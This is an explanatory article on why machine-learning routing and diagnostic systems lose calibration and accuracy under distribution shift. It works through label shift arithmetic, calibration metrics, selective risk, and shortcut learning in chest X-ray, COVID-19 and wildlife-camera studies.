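# Why AI routing and decision systems fail on unfamiliar cases while reporting high confidence

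## What distribution shift is and what a confidence score reports

Many organisations use machine-learning systems to sort or decide incoming cases. A bank's model routes customers' messages to the teams that should answer them, and a hospital's model picks which scans a radiologist sees first. The system usually gives each answer a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that people read as the chance that the answer is right. The operator lets the system act alone when the score is above a chosen value, called the automation threshold, and sends cases below it to a person.

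Both routing systems and decision agents run this way. A routing system sends each case to one of several handlers, such as a clinic, a human reviewer or another AI model. A decision agent is an AI system whose output takes effect or triggers further actions without a person deciding each case. The two overlap, because a router that puts a sick patient in the slow queue has in effect made a decision about her. In both, the threshold determines which mistakes a person has a chance to catch.

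Distribution shift is the difference between the cases in a model's training and test data and the cases it receives in use. An out-of-distribution case is of a kind that was absent or very rare in the training data. Developers choose the confidence threshold using data they already have, which tend to resemble the training data, but later cases may differ. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) describes a bank whose router passes a message to a human whenever its confidence is under 90%. When the bank set that threshold, one message in ten was a complaint. After a service outage, four in ten are complaints. The model, the threshold and the way each kind of message reads have not changed, but a score of 0.9 may no longer mean the same thing, and the share of messages that reach a human may change.

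### Three kinds of shift

A system receives an input $X$, such as a message or a scan, for which the right answer is $Y$. The joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ describes how often each input occurs with each answer. It equals $P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$, where $P(X)$ is the mix of inputs and $P(Y\mid X)$ gives the probability of each answer for a particular input. It also equals $P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$, where $P(Y)$ is how common each answer is and $P(X\mid Y)$ describes what cases with a particular answer look like. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a documentation page for a toolkit that monitors machine-learning data, sorts shifts by which factor changes between training ($t$) and deployment ($d$).

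In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between input and answer stays the same: $P_t(X) \neq P_d(X)$ but $P_t(Y\mid X) = P_d(Y\mid X)$. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the open textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the model had no drawings to learn from.

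In label shift, the answers become more or less common, but the cases with each answer look the same as before. Formally, $P_t(Y) \neq P_d(Y)$ but $P_t(X\mid Y) = P_d(X\mid Y)$. Diagnosis is the usual example. Flu is common in January and rare in July, but a person with flu has much the same fever in both months.

In concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes, so $P_t(Y\mid X) \neq P_d(Y\mid X)$. The textbook's example is American words for soft drinks. The same word in the same sentence can mean a particular cola in one state and any fizzy drink in another. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest kind of shift for any learning system, because the change happens outside the learning procedure and no system can be robust to arbitrary changes in what counts as correct. When the task really has changed, the textbook advises collecting new labels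 and training again.

The three kinds of shift affect confidence scores differently because a confidence score estimates $P(Y\mid X)$, the probability of an answer given the input. Covariate shift doesn't change $P(Y\mid X)$, so a model that had it exactly right for every possible input would stay right. But real models learn it only where they have data, and extrapolate elsewhere. Label shift changes $P(Y\mid X)$ because, by Bayes' rule, it is proportional to $P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y)$, and $P(Y)$ has changed. Concept shift is by definition a change in $P(Y\mid X)$.

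Real shifts rarely fit a single type. The textbook describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients and collected blood from university students as healthy controls. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or exercise, but none of these would help it tell whether an older man had the disease. The inputs would shift as soon as the test was used on real patients, and the model would have learned a shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no stable link to it.

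Operators often can't tell which kind of shift has happened without fresh labels. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the extreme case, in which the inputs stay exactly the same but every label flips, so that all cats now count as dogs. Nothing in the unlabelled data reveals the change. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under the assumptions of its analysis, data alone cannot distinguish even the two milder kinds, label shift and covariate shift. A fall in average confidence is a useful warning, as DataEval explains, but monitoring it misses any shift in which the model's confidence stays high while its predictions are wrong, and neural networks can give high scores to inputs unlike anything in their training data.

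### What a change in prevalence does to an alarm

Label shift is the easiest kind to work through because it needs only arithmetic. For example, a test might have a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of positive cases, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it clears 90% of negative ones. Both numbers depend only on what positive and negative cases look like, $P(X\mid Y)$, so they stay the same under pure label shift. The test might then be used in two places, one where 20% of cases are positive and one where 2% are.

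| Per 1,000 cases | 20% positive | 2% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
| Negative cases | 800 | 980 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 180 of 260, or 69% | 18 of 116, or about 16% |

The positive predictive value, in the last row, falls from 69% to about 16% even though the model has not changed. It falls only because there are far fewer positives and slightly more negatives that the model can wrongly flag as positive.

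Repeating the calculation in odds shows what happens to a confidence score. An alarm multiplies the odds that a case is positive by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, or 0.9/0.1 = 9. In the first setting, where 20% of cases are positive, an alarm raises the odds from 0.25 (20 to 80) to 2.25, a probability of 69%. In the second, where 2% are positive, it raises them from about 0.02 (2 to 98) to about 0.18, a probability of about 16%. A system that learned in the first setting and gives every alarm a confidence of 0.69 is correctly calibrated there. If it is moved to the second setting, it still reports 0.69, although only about one in six of its alarms is correct.

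An operator who knows the new prevalence can repair this. Multiply the old probability of each answer by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$P_d(y\mid x) \propto P_t(y\mid x)\,\frac{P_d(y)}{P_t(y)}$$

The catch is that someone has to know or estimate the new frequencies, and the formula assumes that nothing else has shifted.

Performance scores from the development data do not carry over to deployment either. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which covers 30 medical image classification tasks, gives the example of a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both development and deployment. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, a popular single-number summary of correct and incorrect classifications, is 0.70 on the development data and 0.56 in deployment.

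### Accuracy, discrimination and calibration

People who say a model "performs well" can mean three different things. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is how well the scores separate positive cases from negative ones. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the observed frequency.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on how the scores rank the cases, not on their values. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this limitation with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In data on 894 women,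 its AUROC is 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, because the patients would stay in the same order. But surgeons often use a threshold of 10% for the more extensive operation, and after the division even a woman at extremely high risk would fall below it.

Van Calster and colleagues explain that a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each malignant tumour treated properly. An automation threshold sets a similar trade-off between errors and human effort, which works as intended only if the scores are accurate probabilities. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a model that gives every patient the average risk of 20% is perfectly calibrated on average but has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance.

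A contest on early cancer detection shows that a system can rank images well and still be of little use. Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer, so patients have regular endoscopies, nearly all of which find nothing. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on detectors from 11 teams, which the organisers scored on 100 normal images for each cancerous one. Several ranked the images well, but most had a low positive predictive value, the share of flagged images that are cancerous. One team's system had an AUROC of 0.78 in the development phase, but when set to catch 90% of the cancers, its positive predictive value was 0.01. Flagging images at random would do roughly as well, because about one image in a hundred was cancerous.

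Another team in the same contest had an AUROC of 0.832 in the development phase and 0.820 on the full dataset, but its positive predictive value at 90% sensitivity rose from 0.015 to 0.163. The ranking was about equally good both times, so the most likely reason for the tenfold increase is that cancers were much more common in the full dataset.

Van Calster and colleagues argue that AUROC correctly measures ranking at any prevalence, but that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful. They disagree with researchers who conclude from examples like these that AUROC is misleading when positives are rare. Their view seems right, so anyone who quotes an AUROC as evidence for automation needs other evidence that the model is useful.

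For calibration the standard reference is Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every score $p$, the answers with that score are right a fraction $p$ of the time:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer and $\hat{P}$ its confidence. Of 100 answers at 0.8, 80 should be right. Nobody can check this for every possible score from a finite sample, so in practice one sorts the answers into bins, say 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1, and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right.

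A reliability diagram plots that comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, because the answers are right less often than the scores imply, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues point out that the plot does not show how many cases each bin holds, so a large gap may affect only a handful of cases while a small one affects most of the traffic.

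Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts the counts back in. With $n$ answers in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where acc is the share of right answers in a bin and conf its average confidence. Suppose that 600 answers average 0.95 and are right 90% of the time, and that another 400 average 0.65 and are right 65% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.03. For high-stakes uses Guo and colleagues also define the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which here is 0.05.

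A model's calibration depends on the data it is tested on. Iqbal and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list supplied by the user, and that its vendor describes as calibrated. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was at most 0.020 on CLINC150, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, but 0.279 on HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled for hateful and offensive language. Jev gave a confidence of at least 0.9 on 45.5% of the HateXplain posts, and only 67.4% of those answers were right. An operator who had checked the model on assistant requests and then set a 0.9 threshold for moderating these posts would have automated nearly half the decisions and got about a third of them wrong.

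Temperature scaling, the simplest way to adjust a model's scores after training, divides the model's raw outputs by a single number, chosen on held-out data, before turning them into probabilities. Guo and colleagues found it surprisingly effective, but they assume that the training, held-out and test data all come from the same distribution. The adjustment is fitted to the population that supplied the held-out data, and it may or may not help on another.

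### How a calibrated score can hide a failing group

Calibration is an average over all the cases in a bin, so a score can be well calibrated on the population where it was measured and still be misleading for a group within it. For example, 1,000 cases might all receive a score of 0.9. For 900 of them, the system is right 95% of the time, which makes 855 right answers. The other 100 belong to a group that the model handles badly, perhaps patients with a rare condition or customers who write in a second language, and for them it is right 45% of the time, which makes 45. The total is 900 right out of 1,000, so the score looks perfectly calibrated. The bin's point is on the diagonal of the reliability diagram and the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though the system is wrong on 55 of the 100 cases in the small group.

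Van Calster and colleagues list four levels of calibration: mean, weak, moderate and strong. Mean calibration, the least demanding, requires only that the average predicted probability match the overall rate of the outcome. A strongly calibrated model gives the true probabilities. The example above shows how much mean and strong calibration differ, since even when the predicted probability matches the outcome rate at a particular score, that rate is an average over different people.

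The hidden group also explains why a score can lose its calibration even when the model and the individual cases haven't changed. If the small group grows from 100 to 400 of the 1,000 cases, and the system still gets 95% of the large group and 45% of the small group right, it answers 570 + 180 = 750 correctly. Its scores still average 0.9, but its accuracy is now 75%, because the earlier match between score and accuracy depended on the old mix of cases. This is a mild covariate shift, since there are no new kinds of input and the relationship between inputs and answers is the same.

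### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe what an automation threshold does. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles alone. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases. If $c$ is the confidence and $\tau$ the threshold,

$$\text{coverage} = P(c \ge \tau), \qquad \text{selective risk} = P(\hat{Y} \neq Y \mid c \ge \tau)$$

Coverage determines how many staff the operator needs, and selective risk determines how many errors go out unreviewed. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the scores rank the cases well, also lowers selective risk.

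Both numbers are averages over the cases that arrive, so the threshold alone does not determine them. In the bank example, with invented figures, 90% of ordinary messages score above 0.9, and 2% of those answers are wrong. For complaints, the figures are 50% and 15%. When one message in ten is a complaint, the router handles 86% of messages alone and gets 2.8% of those wrong. After the outage, when four in ten are complaints, it handles 74% alone and gets 5.5% of those wrong. The share of messages sent to people and the rate of unseen errors have both roughly doubled, even though the threshold is still 0.9.

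Coverage fell in that example, which gives the staff a sign that something has happened. But if the unfamiliar cases get high scores, coverage stays the same or rises while errors increase.

Iqbal and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it accepted 80% of the development examples, then resampled five test sets to change how common each answer was. Moderate shifts had fairly little effect. Jev's selective risk and ECE grew significantly more than those of a conventional trained classifier on only one of the five datasets, by 2.5 and 1.7 percentage points, and across 2,000 simulated shifts the average difference between the two was at most one point. They concluded that changes in prevalence mattered less than the calibration error the models already had. This is evidence that some shifts do little harm, but it covers only a narrow kind of shift, since the resampling kept the texts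 within each class the same.

New subject matter did much more damage. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested small open language models that pick from a list of options, as a ticket router does. A model with 0.6 billion parameters was right 73.3% of the time on familiar tasks, with an ECE of 0.178. On banking queries with 77 possible intents, its accuracy was 18.4% and its ECE was 0.472. The accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters fell from 91.1% to 55.4%, and its ECE rose from 0.084 to 0.400. Further training combined with temperature scaling cut the smaller model's average ECE under shift from 0.289 to 0.087. But on the banking queries and a set of financial news topics, even the 5% of answers in which the smaller model was most confident were wrong 30–60% of the time, so no confidence threshold could have let it answer many of those cases safely.

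Saeed and colleagues then tried thresholds with a statistical guarantee. The procedure uses labelled calibration cases to compute an upper bound on the selective risk at each candidate threshold, and accepts a threshold only if the bound is below a target, here 10%. The guarantee holds if later cases come from the same population as the calibration cases, but under shift it often failed. With the maximum probability alone as the score, the smaller model exceeded the target in 15 of 27 tests, and its average error rate was 16%. With a score that also used the margin between the top two options and the number of options, it exceeded the target in 5.

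With that better score, the larger model did meet the target in 24 of 27 tests, by handing over more cases. It answered 89.1% of familiar inputs and 55.8% of shifted ones. An automation threshold should behave this way, but the share of cases going to people rises from about 11% to 44%, so an operator who staffed for the first figure would have about four times as many cases to review as planned. However, when the researchers deleted the correct option from the list, so that every possible answer was wrong, the same rule abstained on only 17% of the cases.

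Abstaining works only if low scores mark the hard cases, and they do so less reliably as shift grows. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested this partly on photographs with artificial corruption at five levels of severity. As the corruption worsened, the results fell further below what an ideal ranking of the same answers would allow, and the systems became "over-confidently wrong".

A designer could set the threshold for the worst group rather than the average. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) tested this by certifying a separate threshold for each group and applying the strictest one to all of them. For one common type of statistical bound, the share of runs that exceeded the error limit fell from 11–30% to 0–7%. But at a 10% limit, coverage also fell from 62% to 2%, so people would still decide 98% of cases. Coverage fell partly because each group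 had few calibration cases and partly because the hardest group's threshold applied to every group.

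## Chest X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital

A separate threshold for each group helps only if the developers know which groups matter. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The hospital turned out to be the group that mattered, because pneumonia was nearly thirty times as common at one hospital as at another, and a network could identify an X-ray's hospital from the image alone.

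| Source | X-rays | Patients | X-rays with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 12,904 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 1.0% |

Part of the difference came from the patients themselves. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels also differed. The software that read Mount Sinai's radiology reports counted an image as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sources used.

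The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They held back 20% of the patients from each of those hospitals for testing. They used the Indiana data for external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from a place whose data wasn't used to build it. The table gives the AUROC of each network on each test set.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
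|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained on images from a single hospital did significantly worse at the other hospital. Neither did significantly worse on the Indiana images, but only 39 of those showed pneumonia, too few to detect a modest drop in performance.

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test set but only 0.805 and 0.733 on the two hospitals separately. AUROC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In about three-quarters of the pairs in the pooled set, the patients come from different hospitals, and the one with pneumonia is nearly always from Mount Sinai. So a network can get most pairs right by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues tested this by ignoring the images and ranking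 every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, which gave an AUROC of 0.861.

A network trained to recognise the hospital was right on 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.59% of Indiana images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. Image processing or compression may leave traces across the whole picture that identify the hospital.

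A model built for a single hospital can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

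### Changing the pneumonia rates on purpose

Zech and colleagues tested whether a network uses the hospital to predict pneumonia, since another network's ability to recognise the hospital doesn't prove this. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed. They trained a network on each set and tested it on held-out patients from the two hospitals and on the Indiana images.

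| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Internal AUROC | Indiana AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the internal test. As the rates diverged, the internal score rose, and in each unequal set it was significantly higher than the Indiana score. The decline in the Indiana scores is less certain, because with 39 cases the confidence intervals are wide and overlap. Still, a developer who picked the network with the best internal score would have chosen the one that scored lowest of the five in Indiana.

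The confidence scores were not reliable across hospitals either. A calibration slope compares observed risk with predicted risk and should be 1. It was 0.047 when the Mount Sinai network scored NIH patients, which means its scores varied far more than the patients' real risks did. It was 10.4 when the NIH network scored Mount Sinai patients, so those scores varied far less than the real risks.

### COVID-19 detectors

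A more extreme case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers published networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays with apparently high accuracy. Many had taken their positive and negative images from different collections. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a training set of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021), using 408 positive images, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

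The networks did well on held-out images from the same collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in one region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly elsewhere, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region and research team. The gap remained when simpler networks were used. It also remained when counting only the Spanish patients in whose X-rays a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19, so a difference in labelling is unlikely to have been the cause.

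DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images. They swapped the left-right markers of one positive and one negative X-ray. The negative image's predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and the positive image's fell by 5.63. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to appear in the positive images, also raised the score. The networks could detect some genuine signs in the lungs, but the researchers concluded that these accounted for only a minority of the performance.

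### Why a shortcut raises confidence as well as error

Shortcut learning raises a model's confidence because the training procedure treats the surface feature as evidence like any other. Suppose that 10% of patients at the training hospital have pneumonia, and that one scanner's marker appears on 40% of X-rays with pneumonia and 2% of those without. The likelihood ratio of the marker is 40/2 = 20. Multiplying the odds by it gives the risk of a patient whose X-ray has the marker:

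$$\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times 20 = 2.22, \qquad \frac{2.22}{1+2.22} = 0.69$$

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have pneumonia, and 40 of those have the marker. The marker also appears in 18 of the 900 patients without pneumonia. So 40 of the 58 patients with the marker, or 69%, have pneumonia.

Training moves the network towards that score because the usual training objective penalises scores that are far from the correct labels, and giving marked patients 69% incurs a smaller penalty than giving them 10%. A marker is also much easier to detect than a faint shadow in the lung. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) explain that such simple features let a model reach high confidence more easily. Once the network has reduced its error by using the marker, the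 remaining error pushes it less strongly towards learning the shadow.

At a second hospital, 10% of patients also have pneumonia, but the marker appears equally often on sick and healthy patients. Its likelihood ratio there is 1, so a marked patient's risk is still 10%. The network still reports 69%, because nothing in the image shows that the marker no longer predicts pneumonia there.

The shortcut can also push a case over an automation threshold. Suppose a hazy patch in the lung has a likelihood ratio of 5 at both hospitals and is unrelated to the marker among patients with the same diagnosis. At the first hospital, a marked patient with the patch has odds of 1/9 × 20 × 5 = 11.1, or a 92% risk. At the second, the true odds are 1/9 × 5 = 0.56, or 36%. With a threshold of 0.9, a system that still reports 92% there would act alone on a patient who probably doesn't have pneumonia.

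Patients without the marker get the opposite error. At the first hospital, 60 of the 942 unmarked patients have pneumonia, so the network learns to give them a pneumonia risk of about 6%. At the second hospital, their risk is 10%. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, describe more generally how ordinary training calibrates each group's scores to its disease rate in the training data, so the scores are too high for one group and too low for the other wherever those rates no longer hold.

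### Why a random split cannot reveal it

Developers normally test a model on a random part of their data that they kept out of training. Zech and colleagues did this, and kept each NIH or Mount Sinai patient's images in the same part so that a network couldn't benefit from having seen that patient before. But a random split copies the link between marker and disease into both parts. In the example, about 69% of the marked patients in the test part would have pneumonia, as in the training part. The scores would look well calibrated, and the marker would raise the AUROC.

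A larger test set from the same hospital would only measure the 69% more precisely. Temperature scaling wouldn't help, because the scores need no adjustment on those data. Developers also use held-back data to decide when to stop training, which favours the version of the network that makes the best use of the marker.

### Tests that can reveal a shortcut

External validation exposed the problem in both studies because the classifiers' shortcuts failed at the new hospitals. It misses shortcuts that also work there. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and these networks still worked at new hospitals, so a COVID-19 detector could exploit either feature at both the original and new hospitals. External results can also differ for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, such as sicker patients or stricter labels.

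The best-known shortcut of this kind is the chest drain. In pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around the lung and can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that lets the air out. Many X-rays in public collections were taken after treatment, so the drain strongly predicts the label. Comparing a classifier's results on patients with and without drains can reveal whether it relies on them, even when all the images come from one hospital. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network whose AUROC was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without.

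Newer models train on far more images, often together with the radiologists' written reports, but several still depend on drains. Kina and Petersen built a training set in which 75% of the pneumothorax patients had a drain and 75% of the others had none. A drain therefore had a likelihood ratio of only 3, making it much weaker evidence than the marker in the example. A conventional network had an AUROC of 0.995 on test cases where all the pneumothorax patients and none of the others had drains. The AUROC was 0.226 on cases where this was reversed, so the network usually ranked a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax above one with an untreated pneumothorax. Two large pretrained medical models had smaller drops, from about 0.89 to 0.57 for MedSigLIP and from 0.90 to 0.64 for MedImageInsight. The test set had only 100 images, though the drops were similar across ten training runs.

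In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models trained on images paired with text. Five detected pneumothorax better when drains were present, and all six were overconfident. Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap when they trained a simple classifier on top of one of the six, MedCLIP. The classifier's AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. It was overconfident in both groups, but slightly less so with drains, so drains can't fully explain its overconfidence.

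Comparisons like these work only if someone suspects the feature and labels it correctly. Software had labelled the drains in patients without pneumothorax, and when Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images labelled as having no drain, three had one.

In a masking test, researchers hide part of the image and check whether the score changes. Sourget and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers still performed well with the lungs hidden. This shows that the area outside the lungs contains usable information, but not how much a model relies on it when the lungs are visible. A blacked-out area is also an unfamiliar input, and no mask can remove traces that are spread over the whole image, like those that identified NIH.

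In one example from *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), researchers asked chatbots to pick a bowel diagnosis from five options without supplying the image. GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and Gemini-Pro all named the same condition, and did so again when the options were reordered. GPT-4o declined to answer. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) argues that accuracy on the standard medical image benchmarks overstates visual reasoning because models rely on shortcuts in the text.

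The most direct test changes one feature and leaves the rest alone, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, built a tool that adds a chosen finding to a real chest X-ray, so that researchers can check whether a model's scores for other findings change. Those scores changed in every existing model they tested. Adding a lung mass raised the scores for all other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points in Ark+, a recent model that was the least affected of the group.

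Some of that rise may be justified, because the edits can change more than intended. For most of the other findings, radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 35–50% of the edited images, although nobody had asked the tool to add one. Training on edited images reduced the problem and improved AUROC for five of six findings in external tests. But each edited image had only one added finding, and the retrained model showed a new shortcut, tending to miss a finding when another was present.

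Researchers can also test the data before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes small classifiers that each look for one known cue. The paper reports that differences in sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative images in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated. This method can rule out only the cues that the classifiers were built to find.

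### When site features carry real information

Some of what these networks learned was true. In Zech and colleagues' data, a patient at Mount Sinai was more likely to have a pneumonia label than a patient at NIH, and a doctor would also consider where a patient was. If a system is used only at the hospitals that supplied its training data, and their disease rates hold steady, scores that use the site will be more accurate than scores that ignore it.

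Removing such information can also make a model perform worse. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) tried several ways to remove traces of an image's source from a model, and the method that removed the most also reduced performance the most. Their source labels came from how the dataset was organised and may not correspond to hospitals, so this result is only suggestive. Boland and colleagues add that methods for separating out shortcut features often assume these features are entirely irrelevant to the task, which may not be true.

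This is a good reason to use the local disease rate, but there is little reason to have a network infer it from the image, since the staff already know which hospital they are in. Within one hospital, the site is the same for every patient, so identifying it can't help rank them. The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, no real improvement on the networks trained at each hospital alone, which had 0.802 and 0.750. An operator could instead enter the local rate through the prevalence correction for label shift, and update it when it changes.

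A cue can also correlate with a disease at every hospital and still be useless for diagnosing untreated patients. Zech and colleagues point out that a classifier that detects pneumothorax by looking for chest drains might do well at many hospitals, but miss the condition in an emergency patient who doesn't have a drain yet. That patient needs the diagnosis far more than one who has already been treated.

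Kina and Petersen's remedy adjusts the network's scores without changing the network itself. They recalibrate patients with and without drains separately, as if both groups had the same disease rate. For the conventional network, this raised the AUROC from 0.226 to 0.73 among patients who had a drain or a pneumothorax but not both, and lowered it from 0.995 to 0.73 among the rest. The network had therefore learned real signs of pneumothorax, which its reliance on drains had hidden. But the method works only if someone already knows that drains are the shortcut and can tell the system whether each new patient has one.

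## Satellite and wildlife-camera models used in places they had not seen

Ecologists leave a motion-triggered camera, or camera trap, in one spot, where it photographs every passing animal against the same background. A classifier can learn to use that background as a shortcut, much as a chest X-ray classifier can use the hospital. If it has learned to label photographs of one clearing "impala", it may do badly on photographs from another camera.

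*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets that test this problem and others like it. Earlier benchmarks mostly used artificial changes, such as blurred or recoloured images, and a model that copes with those may still fail on changes that arise in practice. WILDS includes only datasets on which standard models did much worse when the data changed. It leaves out several real changes that did little harm, including one in which a driving system had to recognise objects in new locations. So it is good evidence of how large a drop in performance can be, but not of how often such drops happen.

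### Three tests built from real places

The iWildCam dataset has 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps in several countries. The model gives each photograph one of 182 labels, which are animal species plus "empty". Koh and colleagues trained the model on 129,809 photographs from 243 of the cameras. They tested it on 8,154 photographs that the same cameras took on other days, and on 42,791 photographs from 48 cameras not used in training.

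In FMoW, short for Functional Map of the World, models classify what a building or piece of land in a satellite image is used for, with 62 categories such as shopping mall and road bridge. It tests models on new years more than on new regions. The training set has 76,863 images from 2002–2013 and covers Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. One test set has 11,327 images from the same years, and the other has 22,108 images from 2016–2018. Both test sets show new sites in regions the training set covers.

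In PovertyMap, the model estimates household wealth from satellite images of 19,669 villages in 23 African countries, and household surveys supply the true values. The researchers divided the countries in five ways, each time training on 13 or 14 and testing on four or five others.

| Test | Measure | Familiar places or years | Unfamiliar places or years |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
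| iWildCam | Accuracy | 75.7% | 71.6% |
| FMoW | Average accuracy | 59.7% | 53.0% |
| FMoW | Accuracy in the worst region | 58.3% | 32.3% (Africa) |
| PovertyMap | Correlation with true wealth | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| PovertyMap | Lower of the urban and rural correlations | 0.57 | 0.45 |

In all three datasets, a modest fall in the overall average hid a much larger drop. For iWildCam, the larger drop was in macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one. A species' F1 score combines the share of its photographs that the model finds with how often the model is right when it names that species. Accuracy depends mostly on the common answers, including "empty", which is the right answer for about a third of the photographs.

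Koh and colleagues do not report a score for the worst camera. Such a score would mean little, because the number of photographs per camera ranges from 1 to 8,494. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) notes that a single error can decide the worst score when a camera has only a few photographs, and instead averages over cameras with at least 50 photographs.

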